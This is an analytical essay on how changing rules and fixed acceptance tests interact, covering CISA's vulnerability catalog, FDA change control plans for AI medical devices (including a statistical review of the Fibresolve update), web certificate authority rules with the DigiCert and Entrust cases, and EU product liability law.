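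The KEV catalog is easy to use for its main purpose because every entry shows when CISA added it and when the fix was due. But CISA can change other parts of an entry without recording the date. One field shows whether criminals have used the flaw in ransomware attacks, in which they lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Glenn Thorpe of the security company GreyNoise found that CISA had changed this field from "unknown" to "known" for 59 flaws in 2025, as SecurityWeek reported. The changes came between one day and more than 1,300 days after the original entry. Ransomware use is not one of the four questions, so these changes do not alter a federal deadline. But a company that had promised its insurer to fix ransomware flaws first would have had 59 more flaws to prioritize, and today's catalog would not show when each duty began.

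CISA also removes a flaw from the catalog if the software maker's update causes worse problems than the flaw itself, and restores it once the maker has solved those problems. In May 2022 it removed a Windows flaw because Microsoft's update was stopping some servers from recognising legitimate users. It restored the flaw on July 1 with a new deadline. An agency that left the flaw unfixed in June 2022 was following the rules, but to prove it the agency would need a copy of the catalog from that month or CISA's announcement of the removal.

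Saving the catalog file each day, with its hash, would settle most such disputes and take almost no effort. The agency's own records are harder to keep. Since June 2026, the length of a federal deadline can depend on whether a server was reachable from the internet, and no public archive shows whether a particular server was reachable on June 11.

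## Pre-approved changes to medical device software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical device software arrange much of the review of future changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes the planned changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

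A significant change to a device ordinarily needs a new application. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and the maker must apply again before making most changes that affect safety or effectiveness. Many moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These need a new application if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. Smaller changes need no application, but the maker must document them. Retraining an AI model on new data can easily count as significant, so a company that wanted to retrain every few months could spend much of its time waiting for FDA.

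FDA proposed change plans for AI devices in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, notes that the agency had accepted some plans before then. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The current edition, FDA (2025), came out in August 2025 and keeps all three. The FDA Group's trade newsletter, *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), reports one change, the removal of references to the Biden administration's AI policies. The 2024 text had cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order.

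The guidance isn't binding, but the law is, and it exempts a change from needing a new application only if the change is consistent with the authorised plan.

### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

**Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. Here, the false alarm rate must fall significantly while sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original figure. The maker also states how often it expects to update the software, whether people or the software itself will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans for devices that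 update themselves, but suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go.

**Modification protocol.** This is the method for making and testing each change, and it has four components:

- Data management covers where new patient data will come from and how the maker will keep test data away from the people who train the model.
- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
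- Performance evaluation sets out the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches hospitals, what users learn about it and how the maker will monitor it afterwards.

The FDA suggests a table that links each planned change to the methods for all four components, so a reviewer can see which test applies to which change.

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the unchanged device with a version that includes each change on its own, and describes the benefits and risks. The maker then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, because changes that are safe separately can cause problems together. For example, one update might make the alarm software less sensitive to small movements in blood pressure while another makes it rely more on blood pressure.

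### Which changes qualify

A planned change should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and it must be specific enough for the maker to test. The three main types FDA gives are better performance from retraining, new or modified inputs, and certain changes in use, such as better support for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use, and FDA generally expects it to keep its indications for use, such as the conditions and patients it is for.

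| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Feeding tube software | Finding more misplaced tubes on X-rays | Looking for collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
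| Ventilator software | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same change, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the first example, the maker discovers by accident after retraining that the device can predict instability. This might save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company has to apply before it can claim the device makes them. The ventilator example is stricter. The plan listed the change, but the company lost the exemption because it could not use the promised method for determining the right answer.

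In October 2025, Jessica Paulsen of FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence described some exceptions to the limit on indications for use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *PCCPs*). FDA had authorised plans for using a device with an additional compatible component and for adding a human genetic variant. Paulsen advised companies considering such changes to talk to the agency early.

### Versions, labels and failed tests

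FDA cites each plan's title and version number in the letter that authorises the device. If the maker revises the plan during the review, it submits a clean final copy. Any later change to the plan will generally need another application, and FDA recommends including a copy with the changes marked. The plan therefore stays fixed while the device changes, so an auditor who wants to know whether a 2028 update was allowed can check the authorised version of the plan and the maker's test records.

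The maker must keep its quality records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after releasing it for sale. Since February 2026, FDA's rules on quality systems have incorporated, by static reference, the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers.

FDA may have edited its guidance without changing the date. In the agency's file dated December 4, 2024, FDA tells device makers to consider patients' "sex" when they choose training and test data. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript with the same date, has "gender" in the same places. Innolitics warns that its transcripts contain occasional mistakes, but the same difference appears more than once, which makes a mistake less likely. An edit like this would matter little to most device makers, but a citation by date alone would not show which text was meant.

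The maker should tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should describe what changed, what data it used and how well the device now works. The labelling should not mention planned changes that the maker has not yet made, because users might think the device already has them. FDA also recommends that public summaries of the device describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, although makers can leave out trade secrets.

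The guidance leaves open whether users can refuse an update, an issue at the centre of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike. FDA lists this among the questions a maker should consider, along with whether the maker will rerun old patient data through the new version and tell patients if the result changes. A patient might want to know, for example, if the new version classifies a scan as abnormal when the old version classified it as normal.

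If an update fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a computer fault. This exception is reasonable, but a maker could use it to explain away a bad result, so a careful auditor would ask for the records of every failed attempt.

If a maker releases a planned change without following the plan, FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines. FDA could also seize the device or seek a court order to stop its sale. A maker can drop a planned change, or submit an ordinary application for it, without breaking the plan.

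### Fibresolve version 2

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and if scans are inconclusive they may need to remove lung tissue, an operation that can be fatal. IMVARIA's Fibresolve software analyses a CT scan and indicates whether the patient is likely to have IPF. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a change plan.

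*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Its authors include IMVARIA staff. Version 2 keeps the original neural network and adds a second one, which uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. The software combines the results of the two networks, or uses version 1 alone if the extra information is missing.

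IMVARIA trained the new network on the patients it had used to develop version 1. It then ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation, none of whom were in the training data. Of the 300, 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases. Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it does not flag.

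| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. The published totals and intervals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them, finding four patients with IPF whom version 1 had missed and removing four false alarms. It was wrong about the other two, missing one patient with IPF whom version 1 had found and adding one false alarm.

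The study reports a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, which it used to compare how often each version indicated IPF. The value is 1.00 because both versions did so for exactly 63 patients, and it does not show that they were equally accurate. Applying the same test to right and wrong answers gives a p-value of about 0.11. This is better evidence of an improvement, but the eight-to-two split could still be due to chance.

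The results were similar for high-quality scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for. Among 137 patients with such scans, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5%, or one more patient out of 40. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, so the extra information did not help with early disease, which is the hardest to detect. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the gains as modest and acknowledge that they are not statistically significant.

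### What a 10-point margin allows

IMVARIA did not have to show that version 2 was better. One of the plan's tests was for non-inferiority, which asks whether a new version could be worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the margin. The margin was 10 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Version 2 passes if

lower end of the interval for (version 2 − version 1) > −10 points.

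The test uses only the lower end of the interval because it is a cautious estimate of how much worse the new version could be. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true difference in about 95% of repeated studies. For sensitivity, the interval runs from −1.2 to +9.1, so the data are compatible with a small loss but not with a 10-point loss. They don't show that version 2 was better, because the lower end is below zero.

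A good average result is not enough to pass. Suppose IMVARIA had tested each version on a separate group of patients, with 83 IPF cases in each, and got the same two percentages. The difference would still be +3.6, but the interval would run from about −11 to +19, because one group might happen to contain easier cases. Its lower end would miss the margin. Using the same patients for both versions removes most of that uncertainty, since only the patients on whom the versions disagree affect the difference. (The study's formal test used a slightly easier threshold than the lower end of a 95% interval, but version 2 passed comfortably by either.)

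A worse version can also pass. If the two versions had swapped results, version 2 would have found three fewer patients with IPF. The difference would have been −3.6 points (interval −9.1 to +1.2), which is still within the margin. For a device that finds 41% of cases, a 10-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that the plan fixed the margin in advance, based on the lower end of the interval for version 1's performance. Version 1's sensitivity on these patients was 41.0%, and the interval started at 31.0%, 10 points lower. The reasoning seems to be that FDA had already accepted a device whose true sensitivity might be as low as 31%. But a smaller study of version 1 would have given a wider interval, and so a more generous margin for version 2. It would be better to ask lung doctors how many missed cases they would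 accept in exchange for the benefits of the update.

The plan also required version 2 to meet the original device's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The lower ends of version 2's intervals were 34.4% and 83.0%, so it met these too. Such fixed minimums are valuable because they stay the same when the device changes.

### Repeated tests and small losses

The 300 patients make a convenient test because doctors have already established their diagnoses, with tissue samples for nearly 95% of them, and a new study for each update would take much longer. Repeating the comparison requires only the scans and both versions of the model, but outsiders can't do it because IMVARIA keeps the model's details secret and other institutions control access to the scans.

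The danger is that a company learns what works on its test patients. Imagine that it builds 20 candidate updates, all exactly as good as version 1, and runs each of them on the same 300 patients. The chance error in the sensitivity difference is about 2.6 points, judging by the width of the published interval. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average appear better than version 1 by

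1.87 × 2.6 ≈ 4.9 points,

where 1.87 is the average highest value among 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. That would be a larger gain than version 2's, and it would come entirely from luck. The effect is smaller if the candidates make similar mistakes.

Nothing in the study suggests that IMVARIA did this, and it describes a single planned change and separate training data. But every later version tested on these patients would make the problem harder to rule out. FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. A maker could limit the number of attempts, add new patients for each version, or have an outside laboratory hold the data and report only whether an update passed.

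Old test data also become less representative. The 300 cases come from records collected between 2005 and 2018 at two American centres, and about 86% of the patients were white. Scanners and treatments change, so a device could keep passing while getting worse for the patients that hospitals now see. Replacing the old cases with newer ones would fix this but make the new score hard to compare with the old one. The maker can address that by running the old and new versions of the device on both sets of cases.

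Small losses can also add up. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90% and loses three points with each update. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, every update could pass under a 10-point margin, even though sensitivity would fall to 75% after five updates. A comparison with the original would probably stop this at the third update, when the total loss is nine points and the lower end of the interval is likely to be below −10.

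Comparing a new version only with the original has a different weakness, which is that it can miss the loss of later improvements. If version 2 raised sensitivity from 80% to 92%, version 3 could fall back to 80% and still match the original. FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest earlier version. For Fibresolve version 2, the original was also the latest earlier version, so the two comparisons will differ only from version 3 onwards.

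Congress took a similar precaution with the devices that competitors use for comparison. A company seeking 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan must use the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version only after FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

### Why few devices have a plan

In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) describes a study by Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis and colleagues, published in May 2026. They found that of 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

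Dabek's team searched FDA's databases for four elements of each device's change plan: a list of changes, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72% of the 43 devices. The public summaries are shorter than the plans themselves, so the plans FDA authorised for the other devices may still contain all four. But a hospital or an outside auditor can usually see only the public version.

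The researchers call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and say unidentified barriers remain. Some likely reasons are less worrying. The final guidance came out in December 2024, two thirds of the way through the period they studied, and companies may have designed many of these devices years earlier. Some companies may also have planned no significant changes. Paulsen said companies still propose plans for changes that wouldn't need a new application anyway, which suggests some overestimate their need for such plans.

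Other reasons concern the time and work a plan takes. At the panel that Al-Faruque covered in 2025, Yarmela Pavlovic of the device maker Medtronic pointed out that a plan shifts work earlier without reducing it. The company has to design tests for changes it may never make, while it is trying to get its first version on sale. Nate Brown of the law firm Akin said at the same panel that an ambitious plan means thinking five or more years ahead and may delay the main application.

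The count may also miss companies that proposed a plan and then withdrew it. If FDA and the maker cannot resolve problems with a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The device would then be counted among the 751 without one. Paulsen said that some proposals were too exploratory for reviewers to evaluate, so some makers have probably withdrawn their plans, though nobody has published how often this happens.

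Timing and lack of need probably explain much of the low figure, but the study's data cannot distinguish their effects from those of cost or rejected plans. A better measure would be the share of devices significantly updated in their first few years for which the maker had planned the update. Paulsen said in 2025 that the number of applications with plans was growing.

### The European proposal

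In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices before they go on sale. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must also approve any later change that could affect safety or performance. In October 2025, Martin Witte of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, said that European makers could use change plans only in the context of the EU AI Act, which has its own provision for planned changes. Al-Faruque reported that Witte had taken part in European Commission discussions about adding such plans to the device rules.

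In December 2025, the European Commission proposed letting a device maker agree on a plan with its notified body and then make the changes the plan covers without asking for approval each time. The proposal is part of a wider reform of EU regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, which would also replace the five-year limit on device certificates with periodic reviews. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the reform can become law.

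The two parts of the reform are connected, because a certificate with no end date covers more changes as time passes, and the periodic reviews would have to catch any gradual loss of performance. Several notified bodies would review European plans, whereas FDA reviews every American plan itself. Unless the European bodies agree on what makes a good test, a manufacturer could look for the one that accepts the widest margin.

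Regulators have started to agree on what these plans should contain. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, describes the same three parts as FDA. Under this document, changes must keep the device within its original intended use, and makers should have a way to block any change that fails its test. Most revisions to a plan would need new authorisation, though some countries may allow minor ones without it.

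The document does not oblige any country to accept plans. A company with an authorised plan in the United States may still need separate approval for the same update elsewhere, and in the meantime hospitals in different countries will be using different versions. The company may instead delay the update everywhere until the slowest regulator approves it, which would remove much of the plan's benefit.

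### Changes outside the plan

A change plan works because the acceptance test stays fixed while the device changes. The company knows in advance what it has to prove, and an auditor can check the result against a rule set before the update. But a device can keep passing a test that no longer measures the right thing. If doctors discover that Fibresolve misses a form of IPF that is rare among the 300 test patients, version 3 could pass every test in the plan and still miss it.

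FDA partly deals with this by expecting makers to monitor their devices after each update and asking whether they have a plan for going back to an earlier version. Monitoring can show that the test needs to change, but that means changing the pre-approved plan, which usually requires a new application. The delay is hardest to accept when the new test is stricter.

Plans also don't cover improvements and dangers that nobody foresaw. Broader plans wouldn't solve this, because FDA can judge a change in advance only if it knows what the change is and how the maker will test it. A promise to "retrain the model as needed to address new risks" would cover almost any change, so reviewers would have nothing to evaluate. Plans therefore suit routine retraining, new scanners and better performance on a known task. When a new kind of failure appears, the maker will often have to file an ordinary application,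 unless the fix is too small to require one.

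## The rules for web certificate authorities

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, do much the same job every day, but the rules they work under changed nine times in 2025. By contrast, a medical device maker working under a change plan changes its product while the test it must meet stays fixed.

A visitor to a bank's website needs to know that the site belongs to the bank. To show this, the site presents a certificate, a file signed by a certificate authority to confirm that a particular encryption key belongs to the site's domain name. The certificate doesn't show that the site is safe. Before signing it, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a random code in the domain's public records. The visitor's browser accepts the certificate only if it trusts the authority. A careless authority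 endangers every site because it could give a stranger a certificate for any domain name.

Authorities and browser makers write the rules in a voluntary group, the CA/Browser Forum. Its main rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, covers how authorities check applicants, when they must cancel certificates and how they are audited. *What are the Baseline Requirements?*, a guide by the certificate authority Sectigo, notes that the Forum has no enforcement power. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla enforce the rules through the lists they each keep of authorities their software trusts. An authority must follow the Baseline Requirements to stay on these lists.

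### Ten ballots in a year

The revision table in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* lists the ballot behind each change since 2011, along with its adoption and effective dates. In 2025, members adopted ten ballots and nine new versions took effect. Changes continued in 2026, and the Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements* lists an amendment dated December 2 of that year.

A change goes through these steps:

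1. A member proposes exact wording and names the version it would amend.
2. Members discuss the ballot for at least seven days, then vote for seven. Under the rule quoted by CA/Browser Forum (2017), a ballot needs two thirds of the authorities' votes and more than half of the browser makers'.
3. The Forum publishes the new text, marked as not yet in effect, and members have 30 days to declare any patents that it would infringe.
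4. The new version takes effect.

A cleanup ballot (CA/Browser Forum, 2026) entered discussion on February 12, 2026 and took effect on March 31. It was drafted as a change to version 2.2.2 but became version 2.2.6 because three other versions took effect in the meantime.

A version can take effect before all its clauses do. Version 2.2.2 took effect in January 2026, but it lets authorities keep using phone calls to check control of a domain until March 2027, and emails until March 2028. The rulebook states these dates in the clauses and collects them in a table near the front, so authorities can find upcoming rules in the current version.

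Each date can also introduce a mistake. A ballot in March 2017 cut both the lifetime of certificates and how long authorities could reuse old identity checks, but it gave a starting date only for the change to lifetimes. The Forum needed another ballot to set the other date. After Zacharopoulos (2025) announced version 2.1.5 in *Results of Review Period*, a reader noticed that the table of dates had a 47-day limit starting in 2026, three years too early, although the detailed clause was correct.

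### The 47-day limit

That limit comes from a ballot to shorten certificates' lifetimes in stages. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) summarises the plan, which also makes authorities repeat their domain checks more often.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 to March 14, 2027 | 200 days | 200 days |
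| March 15, 2027 to March 14, 2029 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The limit on a certificate's lifetime depends on the day the authority issued it, not on the day of the audit. Suppose an auditor in May 2027 examines two 150-day certificates. The authority issued one on March 10, 2027, when the limit was 200 days, so it passes. It issued the other on March 20, when the limit was 100 days, so it fails. A 398-day certificate issued on March 14, 2026 complies until it expires in April 2027, even though authorities can no longer issue certificates that long by then.

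The rulebook also defines a day, as 86,400 seconds, and any extra fraction counts as another day. A certificate that runs from exactly noon on May 1, 2026 to exactly noon on November 17 might seem to last 200 days. But its lifetime includes both the first second and the last, which makes

200 × 86,400 + 1 = 17,280,001 seconds,

or 201 days under the rule. The certificate breaks the limit by one second. The Forum recommends stopping at 199 days to avoid this.

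The authority writes the start date into each certificate, so it could in principle backdate a certificate to get the older, longer limit. Public logs make this hard to hide, because major browsers expect certificates to appear in logs run by several organisations, and each log adds its own timestamp.

Shorter lifetimes also mean that certificates issued under old rules expire sooner. When the limit was 398 days, a certificate could remain in use for more than a year after the rule it was issued under had changed. From 2029, new certificates will last less than seven weeks. But a site will have to renew its certificate about eight times a year, which is impractical to do by hand for a company with thousands of certificates.

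Of the 30 authorities that voted, 25 supported the plan, five abstained and none opposed it, according to Zacharopoulos (2025) in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes one of the abstainers, Taiwan's TWCA, as calling the last cut "too drastic". TWCA feared that sites unable to automate renewal would give up encryption, though those sites have four years between the vote and the final limit to prepare.

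### A version number that nobody could log correctly

Authorities previously had to record their method for each domain check, "including relevant BR version number" (BR stands for Baseline Requirements). In early 2026, three authorities had to file public incident reports about the version numbers in their logs, although such a record seems to be what an auditor needs.

Gable (2026), who works for the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, asked in *Recent incidents regarding recording Baseline Requirements version* exactly when a new version of the rules takes effect. The rulebook gave a date but no time or time zone. Version 2.2.3 took effect on February 16, but the Forum didn't announce it until 21:13 UTC that day, and version 2.2.4 followed less than 24 hours later. Neither appeared on the Forum's website until February 18. An authority that checked a domain on the afternoon of February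 16 could not easily have known which version number to record.

The people who replied disagreed about what the number was for. Ryan Hurst argued that the log should name the version of the rules that the authority's software applied, even if a newer one had since come out. Gurleen Grewal of Google Trust Services, which had logged outdated numbers, had understood the rule to mean the version in force at the time. Grewal added that the company had never needed to search its records by version. Ben Wilson of Mozilla recalled that the number was meant to show which wording of a method an authority had used, because methods sometimes changed slightly without getting a new name.

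The Forum dropped the number in a ballot that Gable (2026) proposed in *Voting Period Begins*. Since July 15, 2026, each log entry has had to show what the authority checked, the method it used, and the date and time. The Forum made the same change to its rules for email certificates in November, saying that the old requirement "is unclear and can't be enforced".

An auditor can use a check's timestamp and a dated history of the rulebook to work out which rule applied. This is more reliable than repeating the rule in thousands of log entries. However, it doesn't show which rule the software followed, which was Hurst's concern. To establish that, the auditor also needs a record of when the authority updated its software.

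### Annual audits against older rules

An outside auditor must examine each authority over consecutive periods of no more than a year, with no gaps between them. Most auditors use criteria from WebTrust, a programme run by the Canadian accountants' body CPA Canada, or from the European standards body ETSI. The authority must publish the audit report within three months of the end of the period. The report lists the period's start and end dates, the authority's policy documents and the audit criteria with their version numbers, and a hash of each signing certificate the audit covered.

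The WebTrust criteria also name the version of the rulebook they use. CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2024) deals with email certificates. Its cover shows that the criteria use version 1.0.3 of the email rules and apply to audit periods starting on or after April 1, 2024, so a second auditor can find the right text years later.

But the text an auditor uses may already be old by the time of the audit. Jim Scardelis, a WebTrust auditor, gave an example in an email exchange with Hurst (2026). For an authority with an audit period from February 1, 2025 to January 31, 2026, the auditor would use version 2.8 of the WebTrust criteria, because version 2.9 applies only to periods starting on or after April 1, 2025. Version 2.8 is based on version 2.0.1 of the Baseline Requirements. By the end of the audit period, the Baseline Requirements were 21 versions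 further on, at version 2.2.2.

Version 2.0.1 omits some important changes, including a rule that has required authorities to check a domain from several places on the internet since March 15, 2025. These checks make it harder for an attacker who has diverted traffic in one place to fool them. In Scardelis's example, the rule would first enter the criteria for the period starting in February 2026, and the authority could publish its report for that period as late as April 2027, more than two years after the rule became binding.

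The authority still had to follow the new rule from the first day, and a browser maker could act if it didn't. The auditor may also look at newer versions where the authority's practice seems less strict than the old text. Using one fixed text is also more practical, since eleven versions of the rulebook were in force at some point during that audit period. A good compromise would be to keep the fixed criteria and add a short list of the most important rules that have become binding since.

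In a 2014 edition of its rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum said it was already working to align its revisions with the audit cycle. In a presentation, WebTrust (2024) raised the related problem that the Forum's rulebooks for different kinds of certificate require different versions of its network security rules.

### DigiCert's missing underscore

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, found a fault in how it had checked some domains. Customers could prove control of a domain by adding a random value to its public records. In one version of this method, the value had to begin with an underscore, which DigiCert had left out (DigiCert, 2024).

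The underscore prevents a clash with a real web address, according to The Hacker News' *DigiCert to Revoke 83,000+ SSL Certificates Due to Domain Validation Oversight*. Some sites let users create subdomains, such as alice.example.com. Without the underscore, a user who created a subdomain matching the random value might have obtained a certificate for the whole site. The chance of this was tiny, and nobody seems to have done it.

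The rulebook makes no allowance for small risks. If an authority learns that it should not have relied on a domain check, it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours, which tells browsers to stop accepting it. The fault affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to an alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre. DigiCert's public incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), gives the times in UTC:

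- **July 29, 02:17.** DigiCert reported the fault publicly.
- **July 29, 22:36.** It had identified the affected certificates and gave customers 24 hours to replace them.
- **July 30, 19:01.** A court in Utah temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates of one customer, Alegeus.
- **July 30, 19:52.** DigiCert postponed the deadline for all customers to August 3.
- **August 3, 20:47.** DigiCert announced that it had revoked all the certificates.

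Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* reports that Alegeus, which provides financial technology for health care, warned the court of severe disruption to its operations. The order covered only Alegeus's websites, so it doesn't explain why DigiCert's other customers got more time. DigiCert said that customers running critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting their services. It tried to identify the customers with exceptional reasons for a delay, but the requests overwhelmed its staff, and on August 1 it gave up and let everyone wait. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for a scam, and most customers had no software to replace certificates automatically.

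By its own count, DigiCert took about 118 hours to revoke the certificates instead of 24. It counted from when it had the list of certificates, but acknowledged that the rulebook is ambiguous about when the 24 hours begin. If they began with the first public report, they ran out almost 17 hours before the court order.

Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it could not grant exceptions because no single organisation owned the rules. The team left the decision to DigiCert, asked for a public report on the delay and said that the delay alone would not be a reason for punishment. One member of the public asked whether DigiCert had immediately tried to overturn the order, and another argued that it should have revoked the certificates without telling customers first. That would have met the deadline, but it could have cut off hospitals and banks over a fault that had apparently harmed nobody.

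CISA's deadlines for software flaws vary with the danger, and a similar scale would make sense here. A stolen key justifies revoking a certificate within 24 hours, but a missing underscore probably does not. With such a scale, however, authorities would have to judge the seriousness of their own mistakes, and they have an interest in calling them minor. The Forum instead kept the 24-hour rule and, since December 2025, has required each authority to declare publicly that it has a plan for mass revocation and tests it every year.

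The audits had not found the fault. DigiCert issued the affected certificates between August 2019 and June 2024, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert revokes customer SSL/TLS certificates due to domain verification bug*, a period of nearly five years with an audit in each. Auditors test only some of an authority's work. Deloitte's *2024 AffirmTrust WebTrust for CA Report EV SSL*, for example, refers to "selectively testing transactions". About 0.4% of DigiCert's domain checks had the fault, so a random sample of 50 checks would have had only an 18% chance of including one:

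1 − 0.996^50 ≈ 0.18.

A larger sample might not have helped. Authorities must also review at least 3% of their own certificates every quarter, which would be about 2,500 of the 83,267 affected certificates. But the certificates looked normal, and the missing underscore showed only in the records of the domain checks. To find the error, a reviewer had to look at those records and know that the underscore mattered.

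### The exclusion of Entrust

Entrust, a long-established authority, lost the browsers' trust in 2024 after a series of failures that it had publicly reported itself. One failure arose from a conflict between two sets of rules. From September 2023, the Baseline Requirements advised against including a certain web link in certificates, but the Forum's separate rules for "extended validation" certificates, which also confirm a company's legal identity, still required it. Entrust removed the link from both kinds of certificate and so issued more than 26,000 extended validation certificates that broke the rules.

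The missing link was harmless, and the Forum later changed the stricter rules to match, but Entrust's response was damaging. After learning of the problem in March 2024, Entrust kept issuing the faulty certificates for a time and at first declined to revoke the old ones. Other reports that spring described more faults and more late revocations. Mozilla published a list of the incidents and asked Entrust for an explanation. Critics found Entrust's first answer too vague, partly because it had promised similar improvements after an earlier failure in 2020.

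On June 27, 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, as shown in the public incident reports. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Google's cut-off date, after a short extension, was November 11. Google dated certificates by their timestamps in the public logs instead of the dates Entrust wrote in them. Certificates from before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so customers had time to move to another authority.

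The annual audits played little part in this. Deloitte's *2024 AffirmTrust WebTrust for CA Report* covers a brand that Entrust owned and Google also excluded, and is dated May 21, 2024, five weeks before the announcement. The browser makers were judging whether Entrust learned from its mistakes, which required several years of reports about what went wrong and what the company promised to do.

DigiCert also missed a deadline that summer, but it stayed on the lists. It had set a new deadline within a day and finished revoking the affected certificates in less than a week, whereas Entrust had questioned whether it needed to revoke its own. The difference in treatment seems fair, although no published rule sets the number of failures that leads to removal.

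### The power of a few browser makers

Exclusion works because an authority has almost nothing to sell once a major browser rejects its certificates. Browser makers don't need a fine or court case to exclude an authority, and evidence is easy to get because anyone can look up certificates in the public logs. Customers can usually buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere within days. Large authorities can be excluded too. Symantec was among the largest when browser makers decided to phase out its certificates after an investigation in 2017, a case that Encryption Consulting also describes. The phase-out took more than a year, and DigiCert bought the business in the meantime.

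The same power allows browser makers to set rules without the Forum. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes from 825 days to 398. Apple announced in early 2020 that its products would reject certificates with longer lifetimes anyway, and the Forum added the limit to its rulebook that July. Apple also proposed the 47-day limit. Google had previously favoured 90 days but voted for Apple's plan almost immediately, according to DigiCert. Any authorities considering a no vote in 2025 knew that Apple had imposed the 398-day limit after they rejected it.

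Browser makers used this power for changes that probably made the web safer, but website owners and the public had no vote. Google also has a conflict of interest, since it runs its own authority and can exclude competitors from Chrome. Publishing the evidence makes an unfair decision easier to spot, but the excluded company can appeal only to the courts. It can fix its faults and reapply to each browser maker, but by then many of its customers will have left. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo about seven months after Google's announcement.

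## Liability when safety rules change after a product is sold

When someone injured by a product seeks compensation, the court has to decide which date's safety rules and state of knowledge to apply. For a product that never changes, this is usually the date of sale. But a maker that sends updates can still fix a product years after selling it, and European law now takes this into account.

### The moment that counts in Europe

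The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on liability for defective products replaces a directive from 1985. It explicitly covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news item, cites a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Only natural persons can claim, and a contract can't limit what the maker owes them, so a cap like the one in Delta's contract with CrowdStrike would not bind an injured consumer.

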